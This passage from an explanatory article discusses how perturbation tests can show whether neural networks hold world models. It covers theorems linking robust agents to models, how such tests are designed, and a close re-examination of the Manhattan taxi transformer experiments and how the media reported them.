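|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here δ is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the true probability P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, goals of depth 51 guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and a guarantee of 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001. An agent half as successful as the best possible one needs a depth of 101 to guarantee 0.1. For rare events, the error can exceed the probability itself. If P is 1%, the error for an optimal agent with goals of depth 51 can be almost two percentage points, so the agent may not have learned whether the event ever happens.

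If every action has only one possible outcome, as on a street map, P is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. The observer then recovers the map exactly, even from an agent with a high failure rate, provided the agent has some success on each goal that the proof uses. If it always fails at one of them, δ is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their procedure for recovering a world model from an agent still worked well on average. With goals of depth 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. However, these agents had already learned explicit models from that experience and used them for planning. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model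 from an agent that has one, but doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other, and that the agent always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions and proves that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model. Richens and colleagues proved, however, that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without having learned anything about the transition probabilities, and that no procedure could narrow down those probabilities from its choices.

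Most importantly for perturbation tests, the 2025 theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. It applies to a taxi that must reach an unfamiliar sequence of destinations, but not to one facing a closed street. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that coping with changes to the environment requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, if two variables always change together, an agent can reach every goal without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know only when someone interferes with one of them.

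### Regulators and thermostats

The idea that good control requires a model is much older. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, such as a thermostat in a house. They measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimises this entropy must be a homomorphic image of the system, which is a simplified copy that may treat several states of the system as one.

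The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens and colleagues say it shows only that such a regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. The response can even be the same for every state. For example, a heavy lid that keeps a box shut in any wind is both optimal and as simple as possible, but it would be odd to call it a model of the weather. Li and colleagues add that the proof depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings, and they see little direct use for the theorem in studying neural networks.

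Virgo and colleagues proved a replacement theorem that does apply to every good regulator. It shows that an outside observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses more. But the beliefs may be trivial, and the model is part of an interpretation that the observer is free to adopt. The theorem therefore also applies to the lid, so it can't help us decide whether a network has a world model in any interesting sense.

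The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is narrower and more informative. Cruise control in a car gives a simple example. If the controller adds engine power in proportion to how far the speed is below its target, it adds nothing once the car reaches the target. The car can therefore hold a steady speed uphill only by running slightly too slowly. A controller that stored the exact extra power for one hill would fail on a steeper one. The usual solution is to let the extra power u accumulate:

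du/dt = K × (target speed − actual speed),

where K is a positive constant. The power keeps changing until the error is zero, whatever the slope, and then stays where it is. As long as the system remains stable, this also works if the car is heavier than expected.

Francis and Wonham proved that, for linear systems, any controller that keeps eliminating the error after small changes in the controlled system must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant slope, that copy is the accumulator, which holds a constant value when its input is zero. A disturbance that oscillates at a known frequency requires an oscillator with the same frequency. For nonlinear systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes conditions under which engineers can construct robust regulators with a built-in model. Those conditions do not show that every robust regulator must have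 one.

Here robustness to small changes implies an internal model, and the controller uses it. But the accumulator represents only a constant force. It contains nothing about cars or roads, so the result gives little support to the idea that a robust navigator must have a street map.

### A map that only the observer can read

The two theorems about agents concern a much richer model, but they show only that someone could recover it from the policy, not that the agent stores it. For example, someone could recover a model of the nine-intersection town from its turn table, even though the table stores only next turns.

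An observer who knows where the intersections are can still rebuild the whole street map from it. The entry at A for destination B is "east", which leads straight to B, so there must be a street between them. Without that street, the entry would be "south", to send the taxi round through D. The observer can find all 12 streets by checking one such entry for each pair of neighbouring intersections.

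The turn table thus determines the whole map, but the taxi still drives into the barrier between B and E because nothing in it works out the streets from the table, removes the closed one and searches for another route. The observer could do all three, and the taxi would pass the closure test if it had a program that did the same.

The theorems don't imply that the turn table has a model suited to closures, because the table isn't robust to them. But the full set of 4,096 turn tables, one for every combination of closures, is robust. An observer could recover from it both the streets and the effect of closing any of them, even though a taxi using the tables would only be looking up turns.

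Richens and Everitt stress that their result holds regardless of the agent's training or architecture. A theorem this general can't exclude a complete lookup table. Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and Richens and colleagues state that their own theorem establishes a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use". *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar distinction about the good regulator theorem, accepting that every regulator must contain a model but denying that the model must be causally active.

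The theorems do show that an agent meeting their conditions must have information about how its environment works. The 2025 procedure takes only the agent's policy as input, so the transition probabilities it recovers must already have been in the policy. A patchwork that lacks the information in the map will fail at some goal or under some change, but the theorems don't show which one a tester should try.

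Moving from information to a representation that the system uses requires a further premise about storage. With a separate turn table for each combination of closures, every additional street doubles the number of tables, so a town with 100 streets would need about 10³⁰. No network could hold that many, so one that handled every combination would need something far more compact. A map with a search procedure is the obvious candidate, though others are conceivable. But no tester can try 10³⁰ combinations either, and a network that has passed on a few hundred may have learned only enough to handle closures like those.

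## How is a perturbation test designed?

A tester can't try every change that a domain allows, so the value of a perturbation test depends on which changes they pick and what they compare the results with. They also need to decide beforehand how systems with and without a world model would respond to each change.

### What to change

All four kinds of perturbation are possible in the nine-intersection town.

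| What changes | Example | What a taxi with a map should do |
|---|---|---|
| Surface feature | Every intersection gets a new name | Drive the same routes |
| Course of events | A police officer at A sends the taxi south instead of east | Carry on to its destination from D |
| Structure of the domain | The town closes the street between B and E | Avoid that street, but keep to its old routes elsewhere |
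| Internal state | A technician resets the block counter of a taxi at D, so that it registers F | Make the turn that would be right at F |

In the last row, the predicted turn is a mistake. A taxi at D needs to turn east to reach H, but if its counter registers F, it is predicted to turn west and leave the town. Turning west shows that it uses the counter to choose its turns.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered the rules of 11 tasks so that the method of solving them stayed the same but the answers changed. For example, language models had to add numbers in base 9, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and run programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

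Wu and colleagues described the new rules in the prompt. A tester can also change a rule without telling the system and check whether it detects the change. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), the system first explores an environment with no time limit. It then enters a version that starts out normal, but one rule later changes. The system has to report the change as soon as it detects it and identify the frame where it happened. It loses points for reporting too early, so it can't succeed by reporting a change immediately.

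A perturbation test works best when it changes one thing at a time, because a failure after several changes could be due to any of them. *World Models in Words* (2026) makes exactly one physically meaningful edit to a correct description of a physical process, such as replacing "down the incline" with "up the incline". It also discards edits that have no observable effect, because a system could pass those items without detecting the change.

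### When the output should change

A system with a world model should give the same answer when a change is irrelevant, and a particular different answer when it matters. A perturbation test should check both requirements, because either is easy to meet alone. A program that always answers "east" will keep its answer after an irrelevant change, and one that answers at random will often give a different answer after a relevant change.

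Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, give exact definitions for learned simulators that take an image and an action and predict the next state. Let x be the normal image of a state, and C(x) the set of images that show the same state with superficial disturbances, such as slight noise. C(x) includes x itself. Let T(x, a) be the state that action a really leads to, and f(x, a) the state that the simulator predicts. In this simplified notation, the simulator is

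- *clean accurate* if f(x, a) = T(x, a) for every normal image x and every action a,
- *robust* if f(x′, a) = f(x, a) for every x, every a and every disturbed image x′ in C(x),
- *robustly accurate* if f(x′, a) = T(x, a) for every x, every a and every x′ in C(x).

Robustness is defined without reference to the truth, T, so a simulator that always predicts the same state is robust, as Rathbun and colleagues point out. They prove that a simulator is robustly accurate exactly when it is both clean accurate and robust. If it is both, then f(x′, a) = f(x, a) = T(x, a). Conversely, a robustly accurate simulator is right about the normal image, because x is in C(x), and gives the same answer for all the disturbed ones.

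Real systems fall short of these ideals, so testers report percentages. A useful report gives the scores both with and without the perturbation. Suppose one system scores 60% in both conditions, while another drops from 95% to 80%. The second is better in both conditions but would rank lower in a table that showed only the drops.

These definitions cover only superficial disturbances. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, also look at changes that should alter the answer. For example, they ask a language model how many trucks someone needs to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. They word each version in 50 ways and collect 50 answers per wording. To produce the wordings, they translate the question through two other languages and back into English, then use another language model to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

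They split the variance of the answers, v, into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | purpose]) + E[Var(E[v | wording] | purpose)] + E[Var(v | wording)].

From left to right, these are the variation due to the question's purpose (here, the number of boxes), the variation due to its wording, and the random variation between answers to an identical question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's average answers to two wordings are 1 and 3 trucks for 150 boxes, and 7 and 9 trucks for 1,000 boxes. The averages for the two purposes are 2 and 8, so purpose contributes a variance of 9. Wording adds a variance of 1. If repeated answers to the same question have a variance of 2, the total is 12. Purpose then accounts for 75% of the total, wording for 8% and randomness for 17%.

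In the experiment, rewording the truck question had almost no effect on the average answer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. But increasing the number of boxes also had little effect. The model would have looked very robust in a test that used only paraphrases.

The shares don't measure whether the answers are right. If the invented model recommended eight trucks for 150 boxes and two for 1,000, the shares would be the same. Kunievsky and Evans say that they measure consistency, not correctness, so a tester who wants evidence of a world model must also check that the answers move in the right direction and by a reasonable amount.

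An older method separates relevant objects from irrelevant ones. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, trained a transformer to predict how the objects in a scene will move. For each object, they removed others that had no causal effect on it at that moment, and measured the average percentage change in the prediction error. Relevance depends on more than distance, since a car far ahead in the same direction may affect a driver even when a closer one in the opposite lane does not. Lei and colleagues knew the true causes in simulations but relied on human labels for real traffic. They call these labels subjective, so some cars labeled irrelevant may have mattered.

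A predictor that ignored all other objects would pass this removal test. A tester can rule that out by also removing an object that matters, such as a wall that a ball is about to hit, and checking that the prediction changes accordingly.

A model can change its output as expected for the wrong reason. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) gives the example of a language model that assigns "cabbages" a higher probability in a passage about an imaginary world of vegetarians. The model may have followed the hypothetical, or it may have learned that "vegetarians" and "cabbages" tend to occur together. The experimenters therefore kept the hypothetical but made the next sentence refer to the real world, where the ordinary completion is correct. For most of the models they tested, the preference for the hypothetical completion fell only slightly, which suggests that those models were relying mainly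 on word associations.

### How large the change should be

Varying the size of a perturbation and plotting performance against it is more informative than testing one size, because a single score can't show whether a system fails gradually or all at once. For example, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that learned simulators tolerated a few distracting objects in a scene but got worse rapidly as the number grew. A test with only two distractors could have missed this. In their study of Manhattan taxi rides, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues varied the probability of overruling the network's chosen turn at each step, using 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 75%.

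Changes to a text have no natural scale, unlike detours. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built a five-level scale for changes to school mathematics problems. A language model altered the problems at a requested level, but its changes were sometimes smaller than requested, so Golsefid graded most of the altered problems by how much of the text had actually changed. Automatic checks, mostly on whether the numbers and meaning were preserved, rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 altered problems.

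Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. A model that starts at 98% collapses when it drops below 78.4%. Because the threshold depends on each model's starting score, researchers can use it to compare strong and weak models.

The amount of changed text is only a rough guide to how much a change matters. Replacing "more" with "fewer" alters a few letters and can reverse the answer, while a complete rewording can leave it the same. Levels from different kinds of change are therefore hard to combine. Golsefid's overall curve for OpenAI's o4-mini falls from 98% with no change to 65% at level 5, mostly because level 5 includes questions with an impossible premise. The right response is to reject these questions, and o4-mini did so less than a tenth of the time. Strongly worded contradictory instructions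 also contributed to the drop. The model stayed above its collapse threshold at every level of rewording, spelling errors, reformatting and added text.

Irrelevant changes also have a size limit. In the framework of Rathbun and colleagues, a disturbance is safely superficial if it is at most half the smallest distance between the normal images of any two states. A larger disturbance could bring the image closer to another state's normal image, so a changed answer might be correct.

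### What to compare the result with

A system's failure on a test is easier to interpret if we know whether a perfect system would have passed. Vafa and colleagues gave the true street map the same detours as the network, and it completed every trip at every detour rate. They made sure after each detour that a route of fewer than 100 moves remained, because otherwise even a taxi with a perfect map could have run out of moves.

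An untrained transformer chose a legal next turn only 3% of the time, so a trained network that chooses legal turns has learned something, though not necessarily a map.

Another control tests whether occasional errors could explain a failure. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the network's routes contained impossible streets, but a network with a good map might also produce these if it occasionally made a wrong turn. They therefore took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. The comparison would be less convincing if the network's errors clustered in certain situations, because the random errors were spread evenly.

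Edits to a network's internal state need similar controls, since any large enough edit may change the output. Beckmann and colleagues chose scenes in which the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the activation pattern for its current intersection and added the pattern for another intersection, from which a different move would reach the destination. In 200 scenes, the network chose the right move for the new intersection 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it only 8% of the time when they used patterns for random intersections, so the result depended on which intersection's pattern they added.

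When the rules change, the tester should check that the system has understood the new ones. In base 9, 45 + 36 is 82. A language model that answers 81 may have ignored the instruction and added in base 10. So Wu and colleagues also asked each model a much simpler question about the altered rules. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number. The number after 48 is 50 in base 9 and 49 in base 10, so the answer shows which base the model is using. A model that answers this correctly but gets the sums wrong has probably understood the rule but can't apply it. The check isn't perfect, because Wu and colleagues had to rely on intuition about which questions were simpler.

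Giving people the same test can show whether it is fair. For example, many people who could draw the virtual version of Tolman's maze missed its shortcut, so a network's failure to find the shortcut would not prove that it had no map. A comparison with people makes less sense for a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, because people don't learn the game that way.

### How a test can mislead

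The altered task may have appeared in a system's training data, and Wu and colleagues did not try to rule this out. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, some programming languages number lists from 1, and the chess position with swapped knights and bishops occurs in a variant called Chess960. A network could have separate heuristics for these cases. For this reason, Wu and colleagues also used the less common bases 9 and 11. Sums in base 8 and base 9 are about equally hard, so if a model does much better in base 8, the likely reason is familiarity.

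The change may also make the task harder for any solver. Base 9 mostly avoids this problem. Two random digits produce a carry 44% of the time in base 9 and 45% in base 10, so a system that used the general method would do about the same amount of work. Detours are harder to control for because they make trips longer, which gives more chances for mistakes. A taxi that makes a mistake at 1% of intersections will complete 90% of 10-turn trips without a mistake but only 67% of 40-turn trips, even though its map is equally good in both cases. To separate the effect of the detour from the effect of the extra distance, the tester needs to compare detoured trips with undisturbed trips of the same length.

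A test can also move the input out of distribution in a way that the tester didn't intend. Beckmann and colleagues found that the trips Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the street map typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in the training data. Situations in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of the training data. A low score could therefore mean that the network had a bad map, or that its training data included too few situations like these. Before running the test, the tester can check for this problem by comparing distances to the destination, trip lengths and the frequency of each situation in the test and training data.

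### A worked design: the locked door

The domain in *EvoBelief* (2026) is small enough for a complete design. An agent has to reach a box in another room, behind a locked door, and there are three keys. Halfway through 40 episodes, the key that opens the door changes without warning. In another version, the experimenters swapped all the colour and room names. The success rate did not fall, so the system was probably not relying on the names.

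The following design adapts this domain for a hypothetical network that controls the agent. At the start of each episode, the network receives a short text that describes the rooms and states whether the red, blue or yellow key works. In training, the positions vary and each key works equally often. Some training episodes have an open gap in the wall instead of a door, but none has both.

| Perturbation | Correct response | Rival explanation that it excludes |
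|---|---|---|
| Move the agent to another square during the episode | Reach the box from there | The network replays a memorised sequence of moves |
| Repaint the walls and rename the rooms | Make the same moves as before | It relies on familiar background features |
| Compare "the red key, not the blue one, works" with "not the red key but the blue one works" | Fetch the red key in one case and the blue key in the other | It fetches the first key that the text mentions |
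| State that no key works but there is a gap in the wall | Go through the gap without a key | It follows a fixed routine of key, door and box |
| State that a key works and the gap leads only to a cupboard | Use the key and the door | It heads for any gap that the text mentions |
| Edit the activations from which a probe reads the working key | Fetch the key that the edit specifies | It registers which key works but doesn't use the information |

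An ordinary search program with a correct plan of the rooms should play the same episodes. If it can't solve all of them, the test is flawed. To check that the network understands the text about the gap, the tester can place the agent next to the gap and the box just beyond it. Each altered episode also needs an unaltered one whose shortest solution is equally long. For the edit in the last row, the control is an edit of the same size in a random direction.

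With 200 episodes per row, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points. A fall to 80% would therefore be hard to attribute to chance.

The tester should report each row separately, because an average would hide the most useful information. A network that adapts when the agent is moved, but still sends it to fetch a key when no key works, probably tracks the agent's position and follows a fixed routine. If the agent goes through the gap when no key works but also walks into the cupboard, the network has more likely learned a rule about gaps than a plan of the rooms.

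## What did the Manhattan taxi test find?

The detour test became prominent through an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on routes through Manhattan. All three gave legal directions almost every time. But when the experimenters overruled one turn in ten, two failed more than 90% of their trips, while the third completed every trip. The gap is more likely due to the kind of route each transformer was trained on than to their difference in size.

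### Three sets of routes

The experiment used public records of New York taxi rides from the first three months of 2014. After Vafa and colleagues removed duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, about 3.4 million remained. The records show only where each ride began and ended, so the researchers filled in the streets between those points using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions, and a typical intersection has two exits.

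The researchers built three sets of routes. The shortest-path set contains the shortest route for each ride. The noisy set imitates drivers avoiding traffic. To make it, the researchers lengthened every street by a random amount and computed the shortest routes again, using 50 different traffic patterns. The random-walk set doesn't use the taxi rides. A program started at a random intersection and followed random streets for up to 100 moves, and its stopping point became the trip's destination.

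| Training routes | Number of routes | Tokens | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million weights, 12 layers |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers |

Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, lists the moves ("north", "northeast" and so on) and finishes with an end token. The networks received no coordinates or map. Vafa and colleagues used the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but trained their networks from scratch. They tried a small and a large network on each set of routes and kept whichever predicted unseen routes better.

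The networks then gave directions between pairs of intersections that had not occurred together as origin and destination in training. Between 96% and 99% of the trips were valid, meaning every move was legal and the trip ended at its destination. The shortest-path network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The networks also did well on two standard checks. Their preferred next move was legal nearly 100% of the time. Picking one of the eight directions at random would give a legal move about 27% of the time at an average intersection, so the networks had learned a lot about the streets. Probes could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with an accuracy of 91% for the shortest-path network, 92% for the noisy one and 99% for the random-walk one, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

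### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

To describe what these checks miss, Vafa and colleagues modeled the city as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that takes a state and a token and gives either the next state or a rejection. For the taxi, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, which is included because the end token is legal only there. With 4,580 intersections, this makes about 21 million states. In the nine-intersection town, "east" changes the state from "at A, going to H" to "at B, going to H". At A, the automaton rejects "north" because no street leads north, and the end token because the taxi hasn't reached H.

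A network has recovered the automaton if, after every legal sequence, it allows exactly the legal continuations. Because a network gives every token at least a tiny probability, it counts as allowing a continuation only if each token in the continuation has a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network recovers the automaton exactly when it allows the right next tokens after every legal sequence. But a network can predict next tokens almost perfectly without coming close to recovering the automaton.

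Their example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a program gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. The program ignores the board, but all seven of its moves are legal whenever no column is full, which is true in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of possible states. A tester who checked only the next move would conclude that the program had almost mastered the game.

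The program's failure to distinguish between boards shows up only over longer sequences. A theorem that Myhill and Nerode published in the late 1950s implies that, for any two different states in the smallest automaton for a set of rules, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may have to be long. For example, suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which holds 5 disks on one and 10 on the other. Every next move is legal on both. The shortest sequence that separates them is 991 disks in the first column, because the fuller board has room for only 990.

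Two positions on a street map can also allow the same next moves but different longer routes. In a large grid, a taxi one block from the eastern edge and a taxi two blocks from it may both be able to move in all four directions. Moving east twice is legal for the second taxi but would take the first off the map.

Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill-Nerode interior of two states as the set of sequences that are legal from both. The boundary consists of sequences that are legal from both states until the last move, which is legal only from the first. The interior can be very large. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has only four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to do so. A network can therefore confuse many states and still almost always predict legal moves.

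### Compression and distinction

The researchers turned this idea into two tests. One of them, sequence compression, checks whether a network treats two routes to the same state the same way. The tester picks an intersection and a destination, then constructs two different routes of equal length to that intersection. The network generates 30 complete continuations of the first route, using only moves it allows. The pair of routes fails if the network would reject any move in any of these continuations when they follow the second route.

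Sequence distinction checks whether the network treats different states differently. Let q₁ and q₂ be two states and s₁ and s₂ be routes that lead to them. B is the true boundary between q₁ and q₂, and B̂ is the corresponding boundary in the network's own output, made up of the shortest continuations that it allows after s₁ but not after s₂. The test gives two scores:

- recall = the share of sequences in B that the network allows after s₁ but not after s₂,
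- precision = the share of sequences in B̂ that really are legal from q₁ but not from q₂.

Low recall means the network misses real differences between states, and low precision means it finds differences that do not exist.

Both tests are necessary. The program that plays cumulative Connect-4 by guessing would score perfectly on compression, because it allows the same moves after every sequence. But its recall would be zero, because it never distinguishes between any two states.

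| | Legal next move | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

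The shortest-path and noisy networks did badly on everything except the standard checks. The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half of the states. When the testers compared only the next move after the two routes, this network scored 100%, so its inconsistencies appeared only further along the trip.

Failing half of the pairs is weaker evidence against the network than it sounds, because a single disagreement fails a pair. If each continuation has 40 moves, the 30 continuations contain 1,200 moves, and a network whose predictions disagreed on one move in 1,700, independently each time, would still fail about half of the pairs. A move also counts as a disagreement if its probability is 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other, which would make little difference to the taxi.

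The results also depend on the threshold. In a smaller run with the threshold at 10%, the random-walk network's compression score was only 0.16. At 0.01% it was 0.79, with a distinction precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.97. At 0.0001% compression rose to 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the network now allowed nearly everything. Vafa and colleagues concluded that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent. That is true by the exact definition of recovery, but the random-walk network comes fairly close at 0.01%, while the other two don't come close at any threshold.

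They also applied the tests to eight language models current in early 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Here a state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far leave open. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" lead to the same state, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. When the statements determined the whole arrangement, GPT-4 solved every puzzle, and the other models solved between 77% and 98%. But GPT-4 scored only 0.21 for compression. The highest compression score was 0.53, from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, although the paper's text wrongly states that no model exceeded 40%. No model had a distinction recall above 0.57.

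The compression test was strict here as well. It used five further statements per pair, so a model that judged 73% of them consistently, with independent errors, would pass only 21% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore have been consistent on most statements, but that is still a poor result on a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

### Drawing the map from the routes

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the city that each network's routes implied, because the metrics do not show what a network's errors look like on a map. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs and had the network generate a route for each. An algorithm then placed the real intersections at their real locations and followed each route. For each legal move, it added the true street. For each illegal move, it invented a street in the stated direction and chose an endpoint that let it follow as much of the rest of the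 route as possible. Each intersection could have only a limited number of streets, and no street could be longer than a set distance, such as half a mile.

The map for the random-walk network has streets that cross over other streets and streets labelled "northwest" that run east. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) describes invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal shortcuts through the grid. Although the algorithm could invent streets, it could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map. Loosening the limits on the streets reduced the failures to 1,323, but the map was still incoherent.

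Some of the map's strangeness comes from the algorithm. The network outputs only a direction and the algorithm sets where the street ends, so a street labeled northwest that runs east is the product of both. The map also accumulates errors, because an illegal move on one trip adds a permanent false street, even if the network passes the same intersection correctly on a hundred other trips.

A control experiment partly answers these objections. The researchers changed random turns in correct routes to match each network's share of invalid routes, which was 20% for the random-walk network, 25% for the shortest-path one and 35% for the noisy one. The resulting maps were much closer to the real one, so neither the algorithm nor the number of invalid routes can fully explain how inaccurate the networks' maps were.

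But the control imitates only one kind of mistake. In an altered route, everything after the changed move still follows real streets from the correct intersection, so the algorithm can usually repair the route with one short, mislabelled street. If the network lost track of the taxi's position, its later moves would suit some other intersection, and fitting them might require a much stranger street. The control therefore makes isolated wrong moves an unlikely explanation, but the network could still have a good map and track position poorly. Beckmann and colleagues later found roughly this inside the random-walk network.

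The sampled trips were also unusually hard because the researchers chose the origins and destinations at random. The share of valid trips fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%. The researchers therefore drew more maps, using 50,000 routes with the same mix of origins and destinations as in training. More than 95% of these routes were valid, but the maps still contained impossible streets. The errors therefore also occur on familiar trips, though much less often.

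### What happened on detours

In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues had each network choose the moves for trips between pairs of start and end points not seen in training, and they replaced each move with a fixed probability. The replacement was a randomly chosen legal move in a random detour, and the legal move the network had given the lowest probability in an adversarial detour. The tables show the share of trips that were still valid.

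| Random detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

| Adversarial detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
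| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard errors are as large as five percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring figures mean little.

In the 1% column, each move has a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 moves, and the chance of making 38 moves without a detour is 0.99³⁸, or 68%. That is almost exactly the share of trips that the shortest-path network completed. The noisy network's training routes average about 52 moves, so the same calculation predicts that it would complete 59% of its trips if it failed after every detour. It completed 52% in one version of the test and 64% in the other. These rough estimates suggest that a single detour usually made a trip fail. Completion rates fell only moderately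 in the 1% column because most trips had no detour.

Detours hardly affected the random-walk network until they replaced more than half of its moves. When they replaced 75%, the network still completed 74% of its trips with random detours and 51% with adversarial ones.

Differences in training data can explain this contrast without reference to maps. A shortest-path network is trained on routes with no wrong turns. Once the experimenters force one, the route so far is no longer the beginning of a shortest path, and the network has to continue from a kind of input that was absent from its training. Random walks are full of pointless turns, so a forced detour closely resembles the data that a random-walk network was trained on.

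The random-walk network also trained on more data than the others and was 17 times the size of the shortest-path network. Size is unlikely to be the main reason for its success, because the noisy network was just as large and did no better than the shortest-path network. The noisy network also trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path network but was no more robust. The variety of the routes seems to matter more. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar contrast between Othello networks trained on random games and those trained on championship games.

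The networks rank in the same order on detours as on the compression and distinction tests, which the researchers take as support for their metrics. But this is weak evidence because there were only three networks. The one trained on random routes did better on all three tests than the two trained on efficient routes, which did badly. The same pattern would appear if each test mainly measured how varied the training routes were.

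### The test did not close any streets

Accounts of the experiment often focus on road closures. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that performance fell sharply when the researchers "closed some streets and added detours". It quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the possible streets cuts accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Quanta Magazine repeats the claim about blocking 1% of the streets and cites the result as the reason a world model is worth having. Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real-world use, scientists warn* also repeats Vafa's remark, but it presents the taxi networks as large language models like GPT-4, when their training data contained only intersections and compass directions.

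According to the paper, the experimenters replaced some of the network's moves with other legal moves, but they did not change the street map or close any streets. Later in the trip, the network could have returned to a street it had been diverted from.

The 67% figure also fits only the shortest-path network, which scored 0.67 with 1% random detours in another version of the paper and 0.69 in the published one. The random-walk network completed 99% of its trips under the same conditions. MIT's statement that detours caused all the navigation models to fail is therefore misleading, unless a model counts as failing when it doesn't complete every trip at the highest detour rates.

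In the detour test, a taxi using the true map completed every trip, so a failure shows that something went wrong in the neural network. If the test had closed streets without announcing it, a taxi could have failed even with a perfect map of the old streets. Closing 1% of the streets would remove about 98 of them, and the taxi would run into at least one closure on about a third of 38-move trips.

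Telling a network that a street is closed would test whether it can revise its map, but nobody could have told these networks, because their vocabulary has no token for a closed street. To run that test, researchers would have to add one and train the networks on a city whose streets sometimes close.

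## Does failing a perturbation test show that a world model is missing?

Vafa and colleagues took the random-walk taxi network's failures as evidence that its map was incoherent. But Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map of Manhattan in the network's activations. They traced most of the failures to the network losing track of where the taxi was on that map.

### The map inside the network

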